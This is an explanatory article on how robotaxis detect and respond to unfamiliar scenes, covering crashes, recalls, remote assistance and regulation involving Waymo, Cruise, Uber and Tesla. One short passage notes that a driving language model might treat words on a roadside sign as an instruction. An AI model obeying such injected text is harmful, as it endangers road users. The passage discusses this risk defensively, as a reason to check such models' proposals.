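Suppose a pedestrian scores 14 for "pedestrian", 11 for "cyclist" and 10 for "vehicle", which gives "pedestrian" a probability of 94 percent. An object unlike anything in the training data might score 4, 1 and 0. The probability of "pedestrian" is again 94 percent, because the formula depends only on the differences between scores. To recover the overall size of the scores, engineers can also compute log Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ), which is 14.1 for the first object and 4.1 for the second. They can then flag objects with a low value.

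Another method is to train several networks separately and treat disagreement among them as a warning. The software can also compare sensors. If lidar detects a solid surface where the camera network detects clear road, the planner can treat the space as occupied without identifying the object.

All these detectors raise false alarms. Suppose one second of driving in 10,000 contains something unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95 percent of those seconds but raises an alarm in 1 percent of the others. It will raise about 36 false alarms an hour, and only about one alarm in 100 will be real. A robotaxi that stopped for every alarm would be useless, but raising the threshold makes the detector miss more real surprises.

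In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board published its findings on the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software detected Herzberg in time but did not predict her movements. According to Fortune (2019), the car's radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then changed its classification several times without predicting that she would cross the car's path. It identified her as a bicycle moving into that path only 1.2 seconds before impact, KPBS (2019) reports.

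At 40 mph, a car travels 100 meters in 5.6 seconds and can stop in about 23 meters. In 1.2 seconds it travels only 21 meters, so even instant hard braking would come slightly too late. The NTSB found that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". This was a design choice as well as a perception error, because the label given to an object affects its predicted path. If the software assumes that vehicles stay in their lanes and pedestrians use crosswalks, it will not predict that either will cross in front of the car. The car also had a human operator to catch such failures, but police determined that she had been watching a television show.

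Degraded sensing is harder to detect when a car must use the affected sensors to check for it. Tesla's Full Self-Driving, the Level 2 system in its private cars, relies only on cameras, so it must detect poor visibility from the same images in which it can miss a car because of fog or glare. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) moved an investigation of about 2.4 million Teslas to a more advanced stage in March. The investigation covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. Tesla concluded that an updated detector of poor visibility might have made a difference in three of them. NHTSA also found other crashes in similar conditions where the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, and suspected that gaps in Tesla's data had led to under-reporting.

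In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent in July, the agency asked Tesla how long its system takes to recognize a problem after fog or glare comes into view, and how long it then takes to alert the driver. It also asked about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The title is suggestive because Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in 2021, but it doesn't establish what the engineers concluded. NHTSA thinks the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the system wasn't working well. A robotaxi has no driver to alert, so its software has to act on the problem itself.

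### Slowing down and leaving more room

Slowing down slightly costs little if the alarm turns out to be false, so it is a sensible first response. The planner can also leave more space around a strange object and allow for a wider range of movements. If a hazard could appear at a distance *s*, a car that takes a time ρ to react and then brakes at a rate *b* can stop in time only if its speed *v* satisfies:

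*v*ρ + *v*²/2*b* ≤ *s*

If the car reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s², its highest safe speed is 32 km/h (20 mph) when someone could step out 10 meters ahead, and 20 km/h (12 mph) at 5 meters. The car therefore has to slow down before it detects anyone, because its only warning is the parked cars and the nearby school.

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car struck a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica. It had just dropped off a passenger outside the school. According to preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), five vehicles were waiting at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth and ran across the street between it and the large SUV in front of it. The Waymo was traveling at 17 mph in a school zone with a 25 mph limit. The girl had minor injuries and didn't need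 an ambulance.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo used a model to estimate that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. A collision at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph, so if the estimate is right, the car's quick reaction mattered a great deal.

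The comparison covers only the reaction, though. It probably uses the reference driver in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), which represents a person who is watching the road when the danger arises. The method tests how a driver responds to a conflict someone else started, and the reference driver's response time determines how demanding the test is. The test doesn't measure whether a careful person would already have been driving more slowly.

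Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that a careful driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off or taken another route. He pointed out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* (2026), Koopman objects to companies calling a crash unavoidable without considering how a competent driver would have responded to the surrounding risks.

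A rough calculation suggests how much the initial speed mattered. At a constant braking rate, the distance needed to slow from one speed to another depends on the difference between their squares. For the Waymo, that difference was 17² − 6² = 253, and for the modeled human it was 17² − 14² = 93. If the girl had appeared at the same distance and each driver had braked over the same stretch of road, the impact speeds would have been:

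| Speed when she appeared | Waymo car | Attentive human |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | 11 mph |
| 12 mph | Stops in time | 7 mph |
| 10 mph | Stops in time | 3 mph |

The table probably overstates the impacts at lower speeds, since a slower driver travels less far before braking and so has more room to stop. Even so, driving 2 mph slower would apparently have let the Waymo stop before reaching her, and a person driving at 11 mph would have hit her no harder than the Waymo did. So Waymo can be right about the car's reactions and Koopman about its speed.

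Whether 17 mph was too fast depends on what the car could already detect. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough. It mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, and says the girl came from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB later found from video that the vehicles were in a queue. A queue outside a school at drop-off time is a sign that children may be getting out, so the case for driving slower than 17 mph seems strong.

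The car may have broken the speed limit shortly before the crash, but the NTSB has not said that it did. A 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet before the crash site, and Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably speeding moments earlier. But the car could have reached 17 mph by accelerating gently after the zone ended.

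### Planning around the problem

If slowing down isn't enough, the car can change its path. If there is a sofa in the lane, the planner can discard every trajectory that passes through it and choose one that goes around, even if the car hasn't identified the object. If the whole street is blocked, the car can take another route.

This works only if the software can identify which parts of the road are usable, and water makes that difficult. Cameras show the water's surface but don't directly measure its depth, and a laser pulse may bounce off still water as it would off a mirror. A detailed map could help in principle. If it puts the lowest point of the road at 12.0 meters above sea level and the edge of the water at 12.4, the water is 40 centimeters deep at that point. This assumes the map is accurate and the road underneath hasn't washed away.

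On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The car had detected the danger but chose the wrong response. The report doesn't explain why, but the planner may have given too much weight to the risk of being hit from behind if the car stopped on a fast road.

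Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, it used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This narrowed the operational design domain without changing how the cars responded to a flooded road. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report.

These restrictions soon failed to keep Waymo's cars away from floodwater in Atlanta. Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that a storm in May flooded streets there before the National Weather Service had issued a flash flood advisory. The company said these alerts were only one of its inputs, but it didn't answer the newspaper's question about floods with other causes, such as a burst water main. In a statement published by Quartz (2026), Waymo said an empty car "encountered a flooded road and stopped", but Engadget's *Waymo pauses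 service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes a car driving into a flooded street.

### Reasoning about the scene

A person who meets a flooded street can use knowledge that has little to do with driving. Water collects in underpasses, and a stalled car with water up to its doors means the water ahead is too deep to drive through. Developers hope to get some of this knowledge from vision-language models, language models that also take images as input. Such a model can describe what is in front of the car, work out what it implies, and suggest a maneuver. It could be especially helpful with temporary rules such as hand signals, where the car has to work out who is waving, at whom, and whether the person waving has authority to direct traffic.

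The most obvious difficulty is response time, since GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds to answer in the SanDRA tests. But not every surprise requires a quick answer. If a car traveling at 40 mph detects water 150 meters ahead, it will have covered 99 meters by the time the model answers. It can still stop in the remaining 51 meters by braking fairly gently, at just over 3 m/s². If a child ran into the road, the model would answer too late to help.

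Engineers can run a large reasoning model beside a faster planner, which keeps the car safe while the slower model works. Or they can use the large model only during development, to label unusual recordings and train a smaller network that is fast enough for the car. The smaller network may lose some of the general knowledge that makes the large model useful in unfamiliar scenes.

A language model's reasoning can also be wrong. SanDRA's language model proposed dangerous maneuvers when told to "drive faster", and a model that can read might treat words on a roadside sign as an instruction. A fluent explanation isn't strong evidence of a good decision, because it may describe the street inaccurately. These weaknesses are a reason to use such models as advisers and to check their proposals separately.

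### Stopping, and where to stop

When the car can't find a safe way to continue, it tries to reach a minimal risk condition, usually by stopping. The software has to compare the places the car could reach, such as its own lane, the curb or a parking lot, and account for any damage to the car. Stopping is a good last resort, but the software still has to assess the situation well enough to choose where to stop and whether to move afterwards.

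On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It then classified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her 20 feet and severely injuring her, as Fortune (2024) reports. Pulling over is sensible after a minor side impact because it clears the lane, but any movement was dangerous with a person under the car.

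The engineering firm Exponent found three errors behind the decision, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position. Koopman (2024) bases his analysis of the crash on reports by Exponent and a law firm, both hired by Cruise. Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles because, it told NHTSA, the software might try to pull over after a collision when the car should stay still.

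A human driver who saw someone fall in front of the car would know that person might be underneath, even with nobody in view. The software needs the same kind of memory. If a person disappears close to the front bumper, it should treat them as still there until it has good evidence that they aren't.

Stopping in the wrong place can also cause a crash. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't approved for freeways onto US 101 in San Francisco. It stopped in the right lane, about 30 meters past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Understanding AI reports that four vehicles got around it safely before an SUV trying to do the same hit a pickup truck. The truck broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet, and two passengers complained of back pain. By stopping, the car kept to the limits of its design domain, but driving slowly to the next exit might have been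 safer. A developer could let a car leave its domain briefly when stopping would be more dangerous, but would then have to test the car's driving there too.

Flooding can also make a normally suitable stopping place unsafe. One rider in Atlanta told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that her Waymo first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety into a flooded church parking lot. Engadget reports that on November 18, 2026, a Waymo in San Francisco stopped in the middle of a flooded crosswalk, and other drivers had to go around it. The mayor counted at least five stuck cars, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). In December 2025, a power cut had also left robotaxis blocking intersections across the city. When one event stops many cars at once, they can block the routes that emergency vehicles need.

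Waymo had been monitoring the November storm for hours and had already reduced its fleet, but it suspended service only after 11 a.m. It suspended service at 4 a.m. on November 23, before the next storm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Keeping the fleet off the road is probably the safest response to a forecast flood, but it doesn't help a car already in the water. On November 18, one passenger's car stopped at a flooded intersection on Fell Street, and Waymo's staff tried for half an hour before moving it remotely into the right-hand lane.

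## When does the car ask a human for help, and what can go wrong?

Every company that runs self-driving cars, including Waymo, has staff who help its cars from a distance, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. But companies differ in what they let these people do.

In remote assistance, the car's own software still does the driving. In remote driving, a person elsewhere steers, brakes and accelerates over a wireless link. A safety driver sits in the car, always watching the road and ready to take over immediately, as the operator of the Uber test car in Tempe was supposed to be.

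A safety driver can look after only one car. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) explains that one remote worker can serve many cars in a day because each car needs help only now and then. But remote driving needs a very fast connection. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds, in which a car at 30 mph travels 4 meters, can make remote driving dangerous. Remote assistance can tolerate a longer delay because the car still brakes and avoids collisions by itself.

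In early 2026 seven companies answered Markey's questions about their remote staff, and they differed on whether staff can drive the vehicles. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) wrote that the truck company's remote staff can't drive its trucks at all. Tesla wrote that its staff may take direct control as a last resort, once the car has slowed to 2 mph or less, and may then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo told Markey that it doesn't use remote driving, but it has a tool that lets staff prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph. As of February, nobody had used the tool outside training.

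### One request, step by step

Suppose a Waymo car approaches a construction site where the cones could be closing either of two lanes. The car's software sends a human a question about which lane is closed. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) explains the system with a similar example. A car may also send a question as an extra check when it could confidently proceed without an answer.

The company's system passes the question to an available agent with the right training. Waymo's agents work from a common pool rather than watching particular cars, and each request usually takes an agent seconds. The agent sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the software has detected, and can rewind the video to see what happened before. Zoox's staff can also hear the street and see the car's planned next move.

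Some questions need only a yes or no. For the cones, the human agent can mark a lane as closed or ask the car to use a particular lane. In the most complicated scenes, the agent can propose a path, which the software checks against what the sensors detect. In one of Waymo's examples, a car waited to follow a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

The software keeps planning while a remote human agent looks at the situation, and Waymo says the car resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone answers. If it can't, it may have to wait for a response. When remote help isn't enough, someone has to go to the car. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a Waymo that blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin until a police officer got in and drove the car away.

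### What operators disclose

The letters, together with later answers to Markey's office, allow a partial comparison:

| Company | Where remote staff work | One-way delay | Can they drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | No |
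| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | No |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not disclosed | Up to 10 mph, as a last resort |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad | No, apart from the 2 mph tool |
| Zoox | United States | 333 ms at worst | No |

Markey's office criticizes Waymo for the longer delay in communicating with remote agents in the Philippines. That delay would matter for remote driving, but it matters much less when a stationary car is waiting for an answer. If an agent takes five seconds to study the scene and reply, another tenth of a second makes little difference.

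About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driver's licenses. Waymo trains them in local American road rules and leaves collisions and contact with the police to a specialized US team. Markey's office considers the foreign licenses a safety risk. The concern is reasonable, since an agent may have to interpret an American sign or signal, but testing the agents' accuracy would be more informative than checking where they got their licenses.

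Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet then of 3,000 cars. That is roughly 43 cars per agent, but not every car is on the road at once, and Waymo keeps the actual ratio confidential.

None of the seven companies would disclose how often its cars need help, and the staffing figures don't show it. Waymo's cars were driving about 4 million miles a week, or 24,000 an hour. If 70 agents worked without a pause and spent 30 seconds on each request, they could handle 8,400 requests an hour, or one for every 2.8 miles. The true rate could be far lower. Motional did say that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its requests in 2022 and now account for about 6 percent.

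### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation that it was safe to go and waited for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says the company had introduced these confirmations out of caution during its early deployment.

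Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that traffic signals began to fail around noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for human help rose far above normal and replies slowed. Some cars stood at dark intersections waiting for a reply. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking its cars or calling them back.

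The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 Waymo cars that entered the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. By the commission's definition, the cars couldn't proceed from these stops without outside help, though in more than 96 percent of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

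People on the street had to deal with the remaining stops. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. Waymos delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The authority also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that is the number of stops, not cars.

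City staff also had trouble reaching Waymo. They called its hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold, the city's emergency management director said at a hearing covered by The Voice of San Francisco. Waymo said at the hearing that it had not canceled trips immediately because it wanted riders to reach their destinations.

### Why a large pool of helpers can still fail

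A shared pool of human agents is efficient as long as the cars need help at different times. Suppose requests arrive at a rate λ, each occupies an agent for a time *s*, and *c* agents are on duty. If λ*s* is below *c*, an average of λ*s* agents are busy, and a car that has to wait does so for *s*/(*c* − λ*s*) on average. If λ*s* is above *c*, requests arrive faster than the agents can handle them, and the queue grows.

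In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, each car sends a question to a human agent after every 50 minutes of driving, and each question takes 30 seconds to handle. The fleet therefore sends 20 requests a minute, which keep an average of 10 agents busy. If the requests are independent, the number of busy agents usually stays within about three of that average, so 20 agents seem like plenty. Under standard queueing theory, about 1 request in 270 will have to wait, and those that do will wait an average of 3 seconds.

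Then the power fails in an area with 300 of the cars, and each of them now needs help after every 5 minutes of driving. Requests jump to 74 a minute, but 20 agents can answer only 40. The queue grows until about 215 cars are waiting and each answer takes more than five minutes to arrive. It stops growing only because a waiting car can't send a new request. Nearly 70 of the waiting cars are outside the blackout, where the traffic lights still work. The company would need 37 agents to keep up with 74 requests a minute, which is almost four times the usual load.

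A stopped car can also cause more requests for help by blocking the cars behind it. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes that robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking other robotaxis. He suggests that a company may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if its system treats each request separately.

Daw and colleagues studied how to staff a remote center when requests arrive in batches, and their analysis favored remote centers over safety drivers. Each batch in their study came from a single car, which would simulate many possible futures and send each one to a different person. A large batch therefore meant that one car was getting a lot of help, whereas in a power cut it means that many cars are waiting for help.

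The 7,000 dark signals don't fully explain San Francisco's backlog. If the cars had crossed all of them before Waymo suspended service, they would have averaged about 20 crossings a minute. Even if every crossing had needed a 30-second answer, ten agents could have kept up on average. The requests may have been concentrated around 5 p.m. or taken much longer than usual, jammed streets may have led to many other requests, or only some agents may have been trained to answer them. Waymo hasn't published the figures needed to settle this.

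Before Waymo explained what had happened, Smith considered three possible causes. The power cut might have disrupted wireless communications, the cars might have rejected the agents' suggestions, or Waymo might have managed the queue badly. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that cellular networks did fail that weekend. Waymo blames the surge in requests, which is closest to Smith's third possibility.

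Koopman similarly told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" and apparently not a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics center at George Mason University and used to advise the federal road safety regulator, wants the federal government to regulate remote operations and require backup for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that large fleets should need additional permits to show they can cope.

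Waymo has since changed its system so that a sudden rise in questions about dark signals triggers an internal alert, and staff can mark a region as blacked out. Cars there no longer need to ask about dark signals, a Waymo product director said in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). This is better than hiring enough people to answer the questions, since the cars had already shown they could cross thousands of dark signals. But it works only for power cuts. After an earthquake, cars would need to ask about other things, such as cracked roads and fallen wires, and the earthquake could also cut the wireless link.

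Zoox says it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available. This limits the number of cars that can need help at once, whatever the cause, but does nothing for cars already on the road.

### The school bus in Austin

In San Francisco the answers came too late. In Austin three weeks later, an answer came promptly and was wrong.

At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus was picking up children on East Oltorf Street, which has two through lanes in each direction and no divider. The bus's red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of what followed.

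Three human drivers passed the bus from behind. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another driver passed the bus, this time on the Waymo's side of the road. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, followed by the driver behind it. Nobody was hurt. This was one of several times Waymo cars passed stopped school buses in Austin that school year.

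The NTSB hasn't yet determined why the agent answered "No" in daylight and clear weather. The agent may have had a poor view of the bus or taken the passing cars as a sign that the signals were off. A slow connection and an agent without a US license, two possibilities Markey's office raises, seem unlikely because the car was standing still and the agent was in Michigan.

Whatever the reason, the car's first response was right and the agent's answer reversed it. Companies say their cars reject unsafe advice, but Koopman (2026) writes in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* that this was apparently not true for school buses. The two claims may concern different kinds of advice. The software can reject a path that leads into a cyclist just by detecting the cyclist, but to reject a wrong "No", it has to rely on its own reading of the signals over the person's, after asking the person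 to check that reading.

The software could instead treat the answer as further evidence. Suppose it is 90 percent sure that the signals are active, and agents answer such questions correctly 98 percent of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is:

(0.90 × 0.02) / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98) = 0.16

With these invented figures, the agent is probably right, but a 16 percent chance of driving past a bus while children may be crossing is far too high when the car could wait a little longer. If the software had been 99 percent sure at first, the chance after a "No" would still be 67 percent. A sensible design would therefore keep the car stopped after a single "Yes" but require further evidence after a "No" before releasing it, such as a second agent's answer or a view of the bus with its stop arms folded.

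Koopman lists what has to go right for remote assistance to work. The car must recognize that it needs help and reduce the risk while it waits. It must be able to reach a skilled person who is available, understands the scene, and has the authority to act. In San Francisco, too few people were available to handle the requests. In Austin, the car recognized the problem and waited safely, but the person apparently misunderstood the scene.

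### Is the helper driving?

Waymo insists that its agents only give advice. Koopman replies in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a person who tells a car the color of a traffic light is doing part of the driving, even without a steering wheel. The Austin case supports him, since the agent's one-word answer determined whether the car moved.

Asking for help may also change the car's SAE level. Koopman says a Waymo arguably drops to Level 2 for some tens of seconds while it waits for help. Smith classifies the car by what it does during the wait. If it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition, it is Level 4, but if it pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't, Level 3 is arguably more accurate. Smith's view seems closer, because Level 2 requires someone to supervise throughout and Waymo's human agents don't. But Level 3 doesn't fit well either,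 because a Level 3 car hands the driving to a person and Waymo's agents can't take over the driving.

### Rules adopted in 2026

California adopted rules on remote staff on April 28, 2026. The rules set license, permit and training requirements for both remote drivers and remote assistants, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The state therefore regulates people who only give advice, whether or not they count as drivers.

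The new regulations also carry out a 2024 state law on emergencies. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), that law requires companies to keep a dedicated telephone line for emergency responders, who may move a car themselves. Officials can also send a company an electronic message marking an area to avoid, and the company must then direct its fleet to leave or stay out. San Francisco supervisor Bilal Mahmood contrasted the law's 30-second requirement with the wait of nearly an hour in December.

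Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate the practice.

California companies must now also report every "vehicle immobilization", including how long the car was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of the company's cars were stuck at once. But a stop counts only if the car is in a traffic lane and somebody then has to retrieve or drive it. If the December power cut happened again, at most the 63 or so manual retrievals would qualify. The definition would exclude the other 1,500 or more stops, in which a Waymo stood for at least two minutes and then drove on by itself.

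## Do driverless cars obey traffic law, and do the fixes last?

California's new reports will publicly count some stalled cars, but there is no comparable count of traffic violations. Driverless cars complete hundreds of thousands of rides a week, so they must obey most rules most of the time. But they also break the law, and Waymo's cars have twice repeated a violation after the company updated its software to prevent it.

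### Why nobody has a good rate

Calculating a violation rate requires knowing how often cars broke a rule and how often they had the chance to. A company's logs could supply both numbers for its own fleet, but companies keep those logs private. Federal rules require operators to report crashes, but if a car runs a red light and hits nothing, the public usually finds out only when an officer, a camera or a bystander catches it.

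Human drivers don't have logs. Police see a tiny share of violations, and the number of tickets they write depends on where they look. Researchers can use formal rules like those of Maierhofer's group to find violations in recorded traffic, but if they counted everyone driving 1 km/h over the limit, nearly all drivers would be offenders.

The best data come from school buses, because many carry cameras that film passing cars. Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses in Austin an average of 1.5 times a week during the school year up to November 20, 2025, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses* (2025). Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said in a statement to CBS News that human drivers committed more than 10,000 violations a year around Austin's school buses before the district began to reduce them (*NTSB opens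 investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*).

Over a 36-week school year, 10,000 violations is about 280 a week, so Waymo's cars committed roughly 0.5 percent of the total. They did better than human drivers only if they made up more than 0.5 percent of the vehicles that met a stopped bus, and the published figures don't include that share. Peña also said that Waymo's cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week, but that figure covers the whole country and may include moving buses.

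### School buses

Atlanta's public schools reported six cases between May and November 11, 2025 in which Waymo cars drove past school buses with their stop arms out, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Videos of the six cases show a Waymo crossing a double yellow line at least three times. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 after a media report about one car with nobody at the wheel. The car passed a school bus's crossing arm, close to children getting off, and then the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA thought similar incidents had likely happened before, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

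Austin's school district had documented 19 violations by Waymo cars, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). In one, a Waymo passed a stopped school bus "only moments after a student crossed in front of the vehicle", while the student was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it fixed the problem. Topka, the director of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked the company whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall. Waymo refused to suspend service during those hours, according to a district spokesperson quoted by CBS News.

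Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have features that keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. While a car was yielding to a stopped bus, the software could classify the car as blocking the bus and drive on to clear the path. The features already existed, but they began to cause this behavior only after a software release on August 20 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September.

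The first event that Waymo traced to the fault happened on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had folded. Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while studying a rise in such violations. On October 30 the company decided to release a correction outside its normal schedule, and it updated every affected car between November 5 and 17.

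Waymo filed the recall on December 10. It covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software, so the filing put the cause on record but didn't change how the cars drove. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, while Atlanta and Austin had documented a total of 25 violations. Some of the other 13 may have involved the same fault without a citation. But Atlanta's cases began in May, three months before the August release, so at least the earliest must have had a different cause.

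Waymo said the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Austin's school district replied that five more violations had occurred in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Some of these may have involved cars that had not yet received the update, but that can't explain the later violations. The district issued its 20th citation of the school year on December 1, and by late January 2026 it had issued at least two dozen, at least four of them for violations since the update. One was the January 12 case in which a remote assistant wrongly told the car that the bus's signals were off. Two days later, another Waymo passed a bus on a special-needs route, according to the NTSB.

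Four violations in about nine weeks is roughly one every two weeks, compared with three every two weeks before the update. The later period included school holidays, so the real improvement was smaller, but the update probably helped.

On November 9, 2026, NHTSA announced a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query investigates whether a recall's remedy works. The agency said most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026". NHTSA also wants to find out what caused the later incidents, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026).

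Violations didn't necessarily become more frequent after the update, even though most of the incidents came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while the corrected software had been on the road for nearly a year when the query began. Waymo's weekly mileage had also roughly doubled by early 2026. Still, if NHTSA's count includes all 25 of the early cases in Atlanta and Austin, about two dozen more must have occurred since the update, far more than the four or so known by late January. The agency may be counting a different set of reports.

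Waymo's reply is strong evidence that something had changed since January. At one citation every two weeks, Waymo would have expected about ten in the roughly 20 weeks of school between April and early November, and the chance of getting none would be e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. Better software is the most likely explanation, but Waymo could also have routed its cars away from bus stops, or the authorities could have issued fewer citations. A car can also break the law without receiving a citation, as the one on September 22 did. So Waymo and NHTSA can both be right if most of the later violations happened before April or went uncited.

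### Construction zones on freeways

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On April 11, 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into a construction zone, and this happened five more times on April 19. Road crews had planned these closures. Waymo restricted its freeway driving until it had improved how it learned of and responded to closures, according to the recall report published by NHTSA.

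On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into a neighboring lane that was closed for construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. A passenger whose car went through a construction zone that month said it sped up despite the signs, lights and police in the distance, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). The police chased the car until it left the highway.

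Waymo's filing gives two causes, which could act separately or together. The software sometimes failed to recognize the construction zone, and it sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo hasn't said what those hazards were. As a hypothetical example, if a truck drifted toward the car and the only open space was between two cones, software with those priorities would steer into that space.

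Waymo decided on June 8 to recall 3,871 vehicles. Its first filing, which NHTSA dates to June 17, described the remedy only in general terms, but the July 2 version gives more detail. The new software recognizes freeway construction zones better, ranks them above other freeway hazards, and slows the car when it may be inside one. It also responds better to emergency vehicles in those zones. Apart from the software changes, Waymo improved how it identifies planned closures and gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered one. The company began installing the software on June 16, returned to freeways on June 25, and finished updating the fleet by June 29.

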